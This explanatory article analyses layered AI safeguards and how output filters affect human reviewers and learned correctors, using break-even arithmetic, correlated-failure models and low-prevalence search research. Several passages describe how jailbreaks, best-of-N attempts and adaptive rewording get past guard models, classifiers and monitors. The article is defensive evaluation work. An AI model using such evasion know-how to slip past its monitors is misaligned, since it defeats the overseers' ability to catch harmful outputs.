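# How output filters affect human review and learned correction in layered AI safeguards

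## What filters, reviewers and learned correctors do in a layered safeguard

A layered safeguard is a series of checks between an AI model and the effects of its output. The first layer is usually training the model to refuse certain requests. Developers then add automatic checks on the text or actions the model generates, followed by people who inspect part of what passes those checks. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use layered safeguards against some of their most serious risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

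Engineers call this design defence in depth. The usual case for it is that every check misses something, but a bad output does harm only if it gets past all of them. The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where trouble gets through only if the holes line up. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model, OpenAI argues that anyone trying to extract hazardous content would have to defeat the model's refusals and then every layer of protection around it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) express the argument as a product of the layers' miss rates, which holds only if the layers fail independently.

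This argument assumes that each layer is fixed, but human reviewers and models that developers keep retraining can change with the outputs they receive. Behind a filter, they see fewer failures, perhaps harder ones, and have fewer cases to learn from. A filter can therefore stop many failures and still help the whole system less than its own score suggests. In a bad case, it could make the whole system worse.

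### One output on its way through the layers

A *failure* is an output that should not reach its user or take effect. An *output filter* is an automatic check that stops, changes or marks a model's output before it reaches later layers. A *reviewer* is a person or AI model that inspects outputs and decides what to do with them. A *learned corrector* is a model trained on examples of failures to detect or repair them. One component can fill two of these roles. For example, a classifier that learned from past failures and now blocks text in real time is a learned corrector, but it is also an output filter for the people who review outputs after it.

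OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards stage by stage. Suppose a user asks Astra to troubleshoot an experiment on a respiratory virus, which is help that OpenAI restricts for people it has not vetted. The model may decline. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such biological requests separately from the classifiers in the outer layers, so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to share a blind spot.

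If the model begins to answer instead, automatic checks examine the text. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers track patterns in the model's internal activity while it generates. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text until a separate check confirms or dismisses the suspicion. Every conversation also goes through a two-tier monitor. The first tier is a fast topical classifier, a filter that only marks messages by subject. Whatever it flags as biological, chemical or cyber-related goes to a slower model called the safety reasoner, a learned corrector that also filters. The safety reasoner places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it belongs in a high-risk class.

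Human review comes late in this sequence, and OpenAI describes it as mostly a review of accounts, not single outputs. An account that crosses OpenAI's risk thresholds gets deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", manual review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, or suspend or ban it. For GPT-5, the human reviewers included experts on biological threats.

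A separate monitor covers Astra's work as an agent, when it uses tools over many steps. The monitor processes the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can pause or end a conversation, though OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. In some products, the user acts as the reviewer after a pause and can read an explanation, check what the agent did and decide whether it is safe to resume.

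Developers then use the records to test and retrain the layers. OpenAI evaluates Astra's misuse monitor on three kinds of material: borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigations team wants the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that has not appeared in production. The test set for GPT-5's monitor included successful attacks that an earlier version had missed. Developers can use a miss to improve the next version of a layer if someone finds and saves it.

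OpenAI discloses much less about logging and review than about the design. The card's chapter on safeguards, a public summary of a longer internal report, omits how many accounts people review and how long the company keeps the records. For customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, OpenAI screened GPT-5's outputs for biological and chemical risk without keeping them. With Astra, the same commitments mean that a detailed explanation of a pause is not always available.

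Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which real-time classifiers block content and more powerful ones review conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does publish retention periods. It keeps the text of a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a violation of its usage policy, and keeps the classification scores for up to seven. By default, no employee can read the conversations it retains, and a small set of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled path, for example after an automatic flag. The automatic layers at both companies therefore largely determine what people review.

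### What to count

Four quantities recur in any comparison of a system with and without a filter.

- The *failure rate* at a layer is the share of the outputs reaching it that are failures. Psychologists who study the same thing in baggage screening or radiology call it prevalence.
- The *catch rate* of a layer is the share of the failures reaching it that the layer catches.
- An *escape* is a failure that gets past every layer.
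- The *break-even catch rate* is the reviewer catch rate behind a filter at which escapes equal those without the filter. If reviewers do better than this, the filter has lowered escapes; if they do worse, it has raised them.

A catch rate always depends on the cases a monitor or reviewer receives. OpenAI's reasoning monitor for GPT-5 caught 83.8% of the dangerous responses in its test set, and 64.7% of the responses it flagged there were dangerous. OpenAI built that set from hard cases, so the 83.8% figure doesn't show how much the monitor would catch in ordinary traffic. Similarly, a reviewer who catches most failures in unfiltered traffic but a smaller share behind a filter may have got worse, or may be facing harder cases.

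The running example is a system that produces 10,000 outputs a day, 200 of which are failures. Without other safeguards, its reviewers catch 160 of those failures. A proposed filter ahead of the reviewers would stop 120 failures and no safe outputs.

### How a filter changes the layers behind it

A filter immediately reduces the number of failures that pass, and attacks on deployed safeguards give some idea of the size of this effect. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctoral-level training in biology to break GPT-5's safeguards through its programming interface. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Three reports contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and OpenAI says its output monitor would have blocked all three. This is a developer's assessment of its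 own filter on a few cases, but this kind of benefit makes filters attractive.

The effects on later layers appear more slowly and take two forms. A *selection effect* is a fall in catch rate because the failures that get past the filter are harder to catch. If a filter matches familiar phrasings, it leaves the unfamiliar ones, and a reviewer who has not changed will probably catch a smaller share of them. A *behaviour effect* is a fall in catch rate on the same failures because the reviewer or corrector has changed. For example, the reviewer may have become less watchful, or developers may have retrained the corrector on less data.

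The distinction matters for the decision because a behaviour effect can raise the number of escapes, while a selection effect alone cannot. The hard failures that selection leaves behind are ones the reviewer was already liable to miss before anyone installed the filter.

Selection can also change how much harm a surviving failure does. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked attackers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 attackers who got past the classifiers on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. On seven of the eight questions, the answers that got through scored lower on average for correct technical detail than answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic notes that attackers moved on once they had a passing score, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, a filter may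 change the mix of vague and detailed answers that get through, and a count of escapes would miss this because it weights both kinds equally.

A filter can weaken later correction in three ways: reviewers see fewer failures, learned correctors get fewer or skewed examples, and information about the failure is lost with the output.

Reviewers who seldom see a failure may stop expecting one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list among the hidden risks of AI systems those that "degrade correction", meaning that a system can weaken the human checks that would have caught its errors. A user who sees a long run of good outputs comes to rely on the system more than its record warrants, and severe failures may be too rare to correct the habit. They also describe review that exists only formally, where the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority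 to overrule anything. Their paper is a perspective piece with no measurements of its own. One indicator they propose is the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. A planted error is a *seeded failure*, a known failure that someone inserts on purpose to train or test a layer.

How far this worry applies depends on where the reviewers' cases come from. Reviewers who inspect what a filter has let through see a lower failure rate than they would without the filter, while those who inspect what it has flagged probably see a much higher one. OpenAI's manual account reviewers inspect flagged cases, so the published account of Astra gives no direct evidence about reviewers who see only what a filter has let through, as those in the running example do.

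Filters can both shrink and bias the training data for learned correctors. When a filter stops a failure and nobody stores it, the corrector has one fewer example to learn from. The bias in the remaining examples depends on their source. A corrector that learns only from what got past the filter sees mostly odd and difficult cases, which could leave it weak on plain failures if the filter ever breaks. A corrector that learns from what the filter flagged has the opposite gap, because flagged conversations include none of the failures the filter missed. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has allowed the company to train models for its trust and safety team on flagged conversations, so examples of missed failures have to come from elsewhere. Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that work across a whole domain, and hires firms to look for others on public forums and black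 markets. OpenAI's synthetic examples fill a similar gap.

Information loss is easiest to see with a *blunt filter*, which acts on coarse features and passes on no score, reason or record. A blocked output is evidence about the model, and often about the user. During one attack campaign on GPT-5, the system blocked participants on average once every four messages, a pattern that would stand out in any account history. Some attacks are visible only as patterns. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that blocks each attempt but keeps no record may handle every output well while nobody at the later layers learns that an attack is under way.

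Deployed systems also lose information in less obvious ways. Some requests to Astra arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can still raise an alert for these requests, but it cannot join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically. Darapaneni and colleagues propose recording, for each request, the verdict of every automatic check, the decision to allow, review or deny, and the reviewer's reasons. Their scheme keeps the full content when the decision is to review or deny. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

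Filters also save work, a benefit to weigh against these three routes. OpenAI uses a topical classifier so that its slower safety reasoner doesn't have to process every conversation about cooking or tax. Human attention is even scarcer, and if reviewers' checks become a formality when they are hurried, a filter that gives them more time could raise their catch rate. How much work a filter saves depends on what it removes. When failures are rare, a filter that stops only failures leaves reviewers with almost as much to read, although it may spare them the slow cases that need a decision and a written reason. Large savings come from letting outputs that the filter judges safe skip review, but then every failure it clears by mistake goes out without a reviewer seeing it.

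## Calculating whether a filter lowers the failures that get through

A filter reduces the number of failures that get through if it stops more failures that reviewers would have missed than it causes them to miss among the rest. In the simplest case, you can check this using the share of failures the filter stops, the reviewers' catch rate without the filter, and their catch rate on the failures that get past it.

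### The break-even catch rate

Let F be the number of failures the model produces in a day, f the share of them that the filter stops, r₀ the reviewers' catch rate with no filter and r₁ their catch rate behind the filter. Without the filter, F(1 − r₀) failures escape. With it, F(1 − f) failures reach the reviewers, who miss a share 1 − r₁ of them, so F(1 − f)(1 − r₁) escape. Setting the two quantities equal, cancelling F and solving for r₁ gives

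break-even catch rate = (r₀ − f) / (1 − f)

Escapes rise only if r₁ falls below this value. In the running example, r₀ is 80% and f is 60%, so the break-even catch rate is 0.2/0.4, or 50%. Counting failures gives the same answer. Reviewers let 40 failures through before the filter was added, and 80 failures now reach them, so they must catch at least 40 of the 80 to keep escapes from rising. If they still catch 80%, 16 failures escape. At 65%, 28 escape, and at 40%, 48 escape, which is more than with no filter.

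If f is at least r₀, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and no decline in review can cause more of the same failures to get through. For example, a filter that stopped 160 of the 200 failures would leave 40, so even if reviewers caught nothing, no more would get through than before. But if a developer trusts the filter enough to release a model that fails more often, F goes up and this guarantee no longer holds.

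The room for decline, the gap between r₀ and the break-even rate, is (1 − r₀) × f/(1 − f). It grows quickly as the filter gets stronger and shrinks as the reviewers get better, because good reviewers let few failures through for a filter to prevent.

| Share of failures the filter stops | Break-even if reviewers alone catch 50% | Break-even if they catch 80% | Break-even if they catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
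| 10% | 44% | 78% | 94% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% | 93% |
| 60% | escapes cannot rise | 50% | 87.5% |
| 80% | escapes cannot rise | escapes cannot rise | 75% |

A weak filter ahead of good reviewers is therefore the most worrying case. If a filter stops 10% of failures and the reviewers behind it would catch 80% without it, a drop of just over two percentage points in their catch rate cancels the filter's benefit. Whether the rate drops that much, and why, depends on how people behave and can't be calculated from these figures.

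### When the filter takes the easy failures

To quantify a selection effect, suppose that 120 of the 200 failures are easy and 80 are hard, and that reviewers catch 95% of the easy ones (114) and 57.5% of the hard ones (46). They catch 160 in total, as in the running example.

Now suppose the filter stops exactly the 120 easy failures. Reviewers who haven't changed still catch 46 of the remaining 80, and escapes fall from 40 to 34. The filter stopped 120 failures but prevented only six escapes, because the reviewers would have caught the other 114.

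The measured catch rate has meanwhile dropped from 80% to 57.5%. The whole drop is a selection effect, though someone who watched only that number might think the filter had made the reviewers careless. There is less room for a real decline than the original 80% suggests. The break-even rate is still 50%, and the reviewers now start from 57.5%, so a behaviour effect of 7.5 points would cancel the filter's gain. If their catch rate fell to 45%, 44 failures would escape. Selection would account for 22.5 points of the total 35-point fall, and a real change in the reviewers for the other 12.5. That change would cause all ten of the escapes beyond the 34 expected at 57.5%.

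The number of failures that escape depends on which failures a filter stops as well as how many. If the filter stopped 60% of the easy failures and 60% of the hard ones, it would again stop 120, but only 16 would escape each day. If it stopped all 80 hard failures and 40 of the easy ones, only four would escape. Both filters have the same f as the one that stopped only easy failures, which left 34 escapes a day with the same reviewers. Someone choosing between filters should therefore ask how many of the stopped failures the reviewers would have missed.

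### When severe failures get through more often

Suppose instead that the 200 failures consist of 190 mild ones, such as rude replies, and 10 severe ones, such as working attacks on a hospital network. Without a filter, reviewers catch 80% of each kind, so they miss 38 mild failures and 2 severe ones. With the filter, 120 mild failures and no severe ones are stopped before review, and the reviewers' catch rate falls to 65% for both kinds.

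Total escapes fall from 40 to 28 a day, but severe escapes rise from 2 to 3.5. Applying the formula to each class separately explains the difference. For severe failures f is zero, so the break-even catch rate is the original 80%, and any decline in the review catch rate lets more of them through.

If one severe escape does as much harm as w mild ones, the filter changes total harm from 38 + 2w to 24.5 + 3.5w, so it increases total harm when w is greater than 9. For many of the risks that lead developers to build layered safeguards, a severe escape seems likely to do more than nine times as much harm as a mild one.

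This example assumes that the filter cannot detect severe failures, but a developer could build one specifically to catch them. A filter tuned on common failures is more worrying, because severe failures may be too rare to affect its score.

### Why two layers miss the same failures

As long as the reviewers don't change, escapes are simply the failures that both layers miss. If two layers judge the same inputs and miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the failures, the share that both miss is exactly

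m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to state when stacking safeguards pays. The first term is the familiar product of miss rates, and the second is what people leave out when they multiply. It is positive if the layers tend to miss the same failures and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

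In the running example, the filter misses 40% of failures and the reviewers miss 20%. The product is 8%, or 16 escapes, which is the result when the filter catches easy and hard failures in equal proportion. When the filter catches only easy failures, 34 escape, or 17%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.46. That is high for this example, because ρ can't reach 1 when the layers miss different shares of failures. Its maximum here is about 0.61, where the filter misses every failure the reviewers miss and so prevents no escapes.

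Below that ceiling, a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't eliminate it. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. Their identity applies both indicators to the same input, but deployed layers run in sequence, and an earlier layer can change what a later one receives. A filter that alters how reviewers behave changes m₂, so multiplying the old miss rates would be wrong even if ρ were zero.

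Layers may not fail independently even if different people build them without consulting each other, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In redundant software, several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. Engineers in the 1980s had hoped that programs developed separately would fail independently.

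They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Both land tails in 26% of tosses (half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36). Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so the figure would be 25% if the two results were independent. It is higher because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

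In the software model, the condition is the input, and its difficulty is the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. Averaged over such pairs, failures are independent only if practically every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications.

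Even when failures are rare, assuming that versions fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of combining them. In one hypothetical calculation, almost 99% of inputs cause no failure in any programmer's version, and a single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five versions lowers that failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence assumption predicts a factor of more than 100,000.

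Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million random cases. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. This may be because some parts of the problem were harder than others. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

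Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every version from the same pool of programmers, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. A filter and a human reviewer have less in common, and their chance of failing together depends on whether the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. They found that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure and can in theory make it lower than under independence. The filter that stopped all 80 hard failures also does better than independence. It leaves four escapes, compared with the 16 expected from multiplying the miss rates, and ρ is about −0.31.

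### How much automatic layers overlap in practice

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap for checks on AI agents, which can delete a database in a single step. Yang scored five layers on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The other four were language models that each read the proposed action and returned a verdict.

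Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rule layer missed 13.4%. The rule layer and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, or seven actions, which is close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

The same counts show how each filter changes the catch rate of the layer behind it. One judge, used as a filter, would leave 59 dangerous actions for the other. The second judge caught 30 of those, or 51%, compared with 89.5% of the full set. Behind the rule layer, which left 75 dangerous actions, the same judge caught 68, or 91%. Its verdict on each action is the same in both calculations, so the drop to 51% is purely a selection effect, caused by which actions the first judge leaves.

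Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer plus a judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. A judge from DeepSeek, which Yang ran separately on two of the three sets of actions, overlapped with the others about as much as judges from a single vendor overlapped with each other. This suggests that choosing an AI filter and an AI reviewer from different vendors does little to reduce their shared blind spots.

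A filter's f can also rise without reducing the number of failures that get through. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalation to a human as a miss. But the pack caught no action that any combination of three judges had let through. Almost all of its new catches came from one set of actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. By contrast, a crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but caught a few that sets of three judges had let through. The pack is a single case, and Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant.

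A layer could also answer "review" and pass the decision to a human, as one judge did for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge missed 1.4% of the actions if escalations count as catches, which made it the most accurate of the four, but an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses. Switching between the two counts reversed five of the study's conclusions, and counting escalations as catches always favored the judge that escalated. For example, this judge appeared to catch 21 actions that the other three missed, but it had only escalated eight of them.

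In a system with human reviewers, the true miss rate lies between the two readings, because an escalated failure still gets through if the reviewer approves it. If reviewers caught 80% of the 47 escalated actions, about nine would get through, in addition to the eight that the judge passed outright, and the miss rate would be about 3%. Yang had no human reviewers and could not measure this.

The good result for rules plus a judge needs some caution. Yang detected no correlation between the two, but formal tests did not establish that they are independent. All three sets of actions come from the project that built the rule layer. On the set it was not written for, the rule layer missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so it would be a weak filter even if it were independent of the judge. On dangerous commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judge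 were only about midway between full overlap and independence.

The study also had no adaptive adversary, someone who studies the layers and changes the actions to get past them. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The near-independence therefore applies to these collections of actions, and a determined attacker could eliminate it.

### What an attacker does to the numbers

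Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an attacker that adapts. In August 2026 they reported attacks on seven safeguards around two small, older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The safeguards included filters for odd-looking text, classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model, a separate language model trained to spot harmful prompts and responses. The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, rewording each one to get past the particular safeguard.

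Rewording makes it unclear what "failing together" means, and Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Shared vulnerability is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker writes a different prompt for each.
- Failure on the same prompt is what the identity above describes, since both safeguards judge one input.
- The residual of the assembled stack is how often an attacker succeeds against all the layers running together.

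None of these can substitute for another. A smoothly worded prompt may pass a filter for odd text but be easy for the guard model to detect. Two safeguards can therefore both be vulnerable to the same request even if no single prompt gets past both.

For shared vulnerability on Vicuna, the correlations among the six safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded each time. Those runs correlated at 0.620 on average, so the correlations among safeguards are not by themselves strong evidence of common blind spots. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, and the three estimates behind the average spanned 0.094.

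In other words, the correlation between two different safeguards was no higher than the correlation between the no-safeguard condition and itself. Most of the correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation by one method and 83% by another. On Llama 2 it accounted for much less, about a third by the first method, so one can't assume the same proportion for another system. Yang's estimates for the judges also varied, with difficulty accounting for 32% to 62% of their overlap depending on how one measured difficulty and scored escalations.

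In the same-prompt tests on Vicuna, two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, so both always returned what the unprotected model would have said. This gave them a correlation of 1.000 with each other, which could be mistaken for a complete shared blind spot.

Attacks on the assembled stack matter most to someone deciding what to deploy. The guard model stopped so many attacks that it obscured the effect of the other six layers, so the researchers also attacked those six without it. On Vicuna, 47% of the requests had got past each of the six layers when tested separately, which might suggest that about the same share would get past the stack. In fact, 57% did. The best single layer let through 65%, so stacking all six gave less than half the improvement expected from the separate tests.

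The stack also refused more harmless requests than tests of its individual layers suggested. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83%. Some layers changed the prompt or the model's response, and together the layers produced refusals that none had produced alone. A filter ahead of human reviewers would interact less with other safeguards if it only blocked or passed outputs, but one that rewrote them could have the same problem.

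The study also shows that f depends on the attack. One filter that flags unlikely text blocked every prompt containing a string of gibberish and none of the fluent prompts. The guard model let through 3% of attacks by one method and 19% by a second method that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. In the running example, suppose reviewers have settled at a 65% catch rate behind a filter that stops 60% of failures, so 28 failures escape. If attackers learn to evade the filter and f drops to 20%, 160 failures reach the reviewers and 56 escape, compared with 40 before the filter was installed. The break-even catch rate for the weakened filter is 75%, so the reviewers' 65%, which was enough before, is now too low.

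A high block rate also does not establish a high f. On Llama 2, one classifier blocked 514 of the 800 attack prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. An estimate of f should include only outputs that would have been failures if the filter had let them pass.

These results come from small models and single prompts, and may not carry over to the systems that large developers run. Neither this study nor Yang's included human reviewers or measured whether anyone changed their behaviour because a filter was in place. Their evidence on later layers is about selection, but the break-even calculation also depends on how far reviewers' performance falls when failures become rare.

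## How well people catch failures that have become rare

People who search images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It appears even when the targets themselves are the same, so it is a behaviour effect. It is less clear whether the effect is large enough to cancel a filter's benefit. Most experiments compare searches in which half the images contain a target with searches in which only 1% or 2% do. The filter in the running example makes a much smaller change, reducing failures from 2% of outputs to about 0.8%.

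### Experiments with rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked untrained observers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of X-rayed luggage. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. They also answered that no tool was there much more quickly when tools were rare. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of bags. Misses rose from 20% when half the bags contained a target to 46% when 2% did.

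*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether professionals with patients to protect do better than volunteers, using radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. The added cases raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 added cases in a laboratory session, where 50% had cancer.

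The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. These cancers were therefore visible to radiologists from the same practice. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

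This study is weakened by the fact that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the rate of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But a false alarm in the laboratory sent nobody for further tests, so the readers may have been more willing to report a doubtful patch there. A cleaner comparison was impractical because radiologists would have noticed if half their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of cases would have required them to read thousands of healthy ones.

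In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new airport screeners on baggage images. The screeners also missed more threats when at most 5% of bags contained one than when half did. Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports similar results for specialists who read cervical cancer tests.

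The habit can also persist after the rate changes. In *The effect of prevalence of disease on performance of residents*, eight trainees in breast imaging read a set of cases, trained on other cases with feedback, and then read the first set again. Four of them trained on cases of which about 10% had cancer. These four then recalled fewer healthy patients for further tests (13%, down from 21%), but also fewer patients with cancer (61%, down from 70%). The group was small, but its members judged the same images before and after training.

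The largest dataset comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players screen luggage. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of trials in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Ten severe failures among 10,000 outputs, a rate of 0.1%, would fall in the rarer group.

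Mitroff argues that players adjust to how often each particular item appears. If reviewers do this, they are probably already bad at catching severe failures, and a filter that removes only mild ones would not make them much worse. If they respond to the overall failure rate instead, removing mild failures would also make them worse at catching severe ones. The game figures don't show which is right, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise.

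### Why people miss rare targets

People miss rare targets partly because they demand more evidence before they say a target is present. This stricter criterion also explains why false alarms tend to fall as misses rise. The criterion can loosen when targets are common. In a simulated baggage search that Wolfe and Van Wert ran, 98% of bags contained a target and observers made more false alarms, according to the abstract that Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. Reviewers who see only outputs that a filter has flagged may similarly stop too many of them.

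In the same experiment, observers did not answer "present" faster when nearly every bag had a target. This counts against the idea that people just rush whichever answer they give most often.

People also miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner. After a run of empty images, stopping early seems safe. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes eye-tracking studies in which observers looked at fewer objects when targets were rare. Eye-tracking can also show whether an observer who missed a target never looked at it or looked at it and dismissed it.

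In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Accuracy, measured as the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, fell from 56 points when half the displays contained a T to 40 when 10% did. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" did much better when Ts were rare, with a correlation of 0.79 between time and accuracy. The correlation doesn't show that slowing a given person down would help, and when Wolfe's group tried forcing slower responses in 2007, detection did not improve.

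Asking reviewers to flag anything doubtful could help those who read a suspicious line but let it go because they apply a stricter criterion. It would do little for reviewers who stop early, because they never reach the line.

Researchers still disagree about parts of this account. Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that observers often see the rare target but press the usual key too quickly. In their experiment, the low prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that later experiments, including one of their own, did not reproduce this result. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early quitting as the explanation for the effect in moving displays.

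### What a cost-minimising reviewer would do

A stricter criterion for blocking outputs can be a reasonable response to rarer failures rather than a sign of carelessness. When failures are rarer, a doubtful output is more likely to be safe, so a reviewer who wants to avoid needless blocks should let more doubtful outputs pass. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how many.

Suppose each output leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. For safe outputs, the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For failures, the distribution has the same shape but its mean is d′, called the sensitivity. A larger d′ means that failures are easier to tell from safe outputs. The reviewer stops every output whose impression exceeds some criterion. Expected cost is lowest if the reviewer stops an output whenever its impression is at least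 β times as likely to come from a failure as from a safe output, where

β = (safe outputs / failures) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

This puts the criterion at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ and gives

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln(β)/d′)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

This calculation assumes that d′ is 2 and that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Without a filter, the reviewer sees 9,800 safe outputs and 200 failures, a ratio of 49 to 1, so β is 1. The catch rate is Φ(1), or 84%, slightly better than the 80% in the running example, and about 32 failures escape. Behind the filter, the ratio is 9,800 to 80, so β rises to 2.5 and the catch rate falls to about 71%, which lets about 24 failures escape. If the reviewer had kept the old criterion, about 13 would have escaped.

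The filter still helps here because reviewers' catch rate stays above the break-even point of about 60%. But it cuts escapes by only about a quarter, compared with the 60% expected if reviewers' catch rate had not changed.

If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the reviewer is right to shift to the stricter criterion. It adds 11 misses a day, which are as bad as about 530 false alarms, but it cuts false alarms from about 1,555 to 710. An organisation that dislikes this result probably thinks a miss is worse than 49 false alarms, and its reviewers may not be acting on that view. A reviewer who hears complaints about every wrongly blocked output and never hears about misses could well act as if misses mattered little.

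The size of the drop depends on how hard failures are to recognise. The table keeps the same costs and the same filter.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Catch rate without filter | Catch rate behind filter | Escapes without filter | Escapes behind filter | Escapes behind filter if the criterion stayed put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 34% | 62 | 53 | 25 |
| 2 | 84% | 71% | 32 | 24 | 13 |
| 3 | 93% | 88% | 13 | 9 | 5 |

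When d′ is low, the reviewer's impression carries little information, so the reviewer relies heavily on the base rate and most of the filter's benefit is lost. A selection effect would lower d′ and increase this loss, but the table holds d′ fixed.

A weak filter barely reduces escapes in this model. If it stops 10% of failures and d′ is 2, escapes fall from 31.7 to 30.9 a day. They would have fallen to 28.6 if the reviewer had not changed.

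Escapes can rise even when the reviewer minimises cost perfectly. If a miss costs 490 times as much as a false alarm, the reviewer starts with a very lenient criterion for blocking outputs and catches 98.4% of failures. Behind the 60% filter, the catch rate falls to 95.5%, and escapes rise from 3.1 to 3.6 a day. Total cost still falls, because the reviewer wrongly blocks far fewer safe outputs. This case is extreme, since the reviewer originally blocks more than half of all safe outputs, but it fits the earlier result that when reviewers are excellent, even a small drop in their catch rate can outweigh the filter's benefit.

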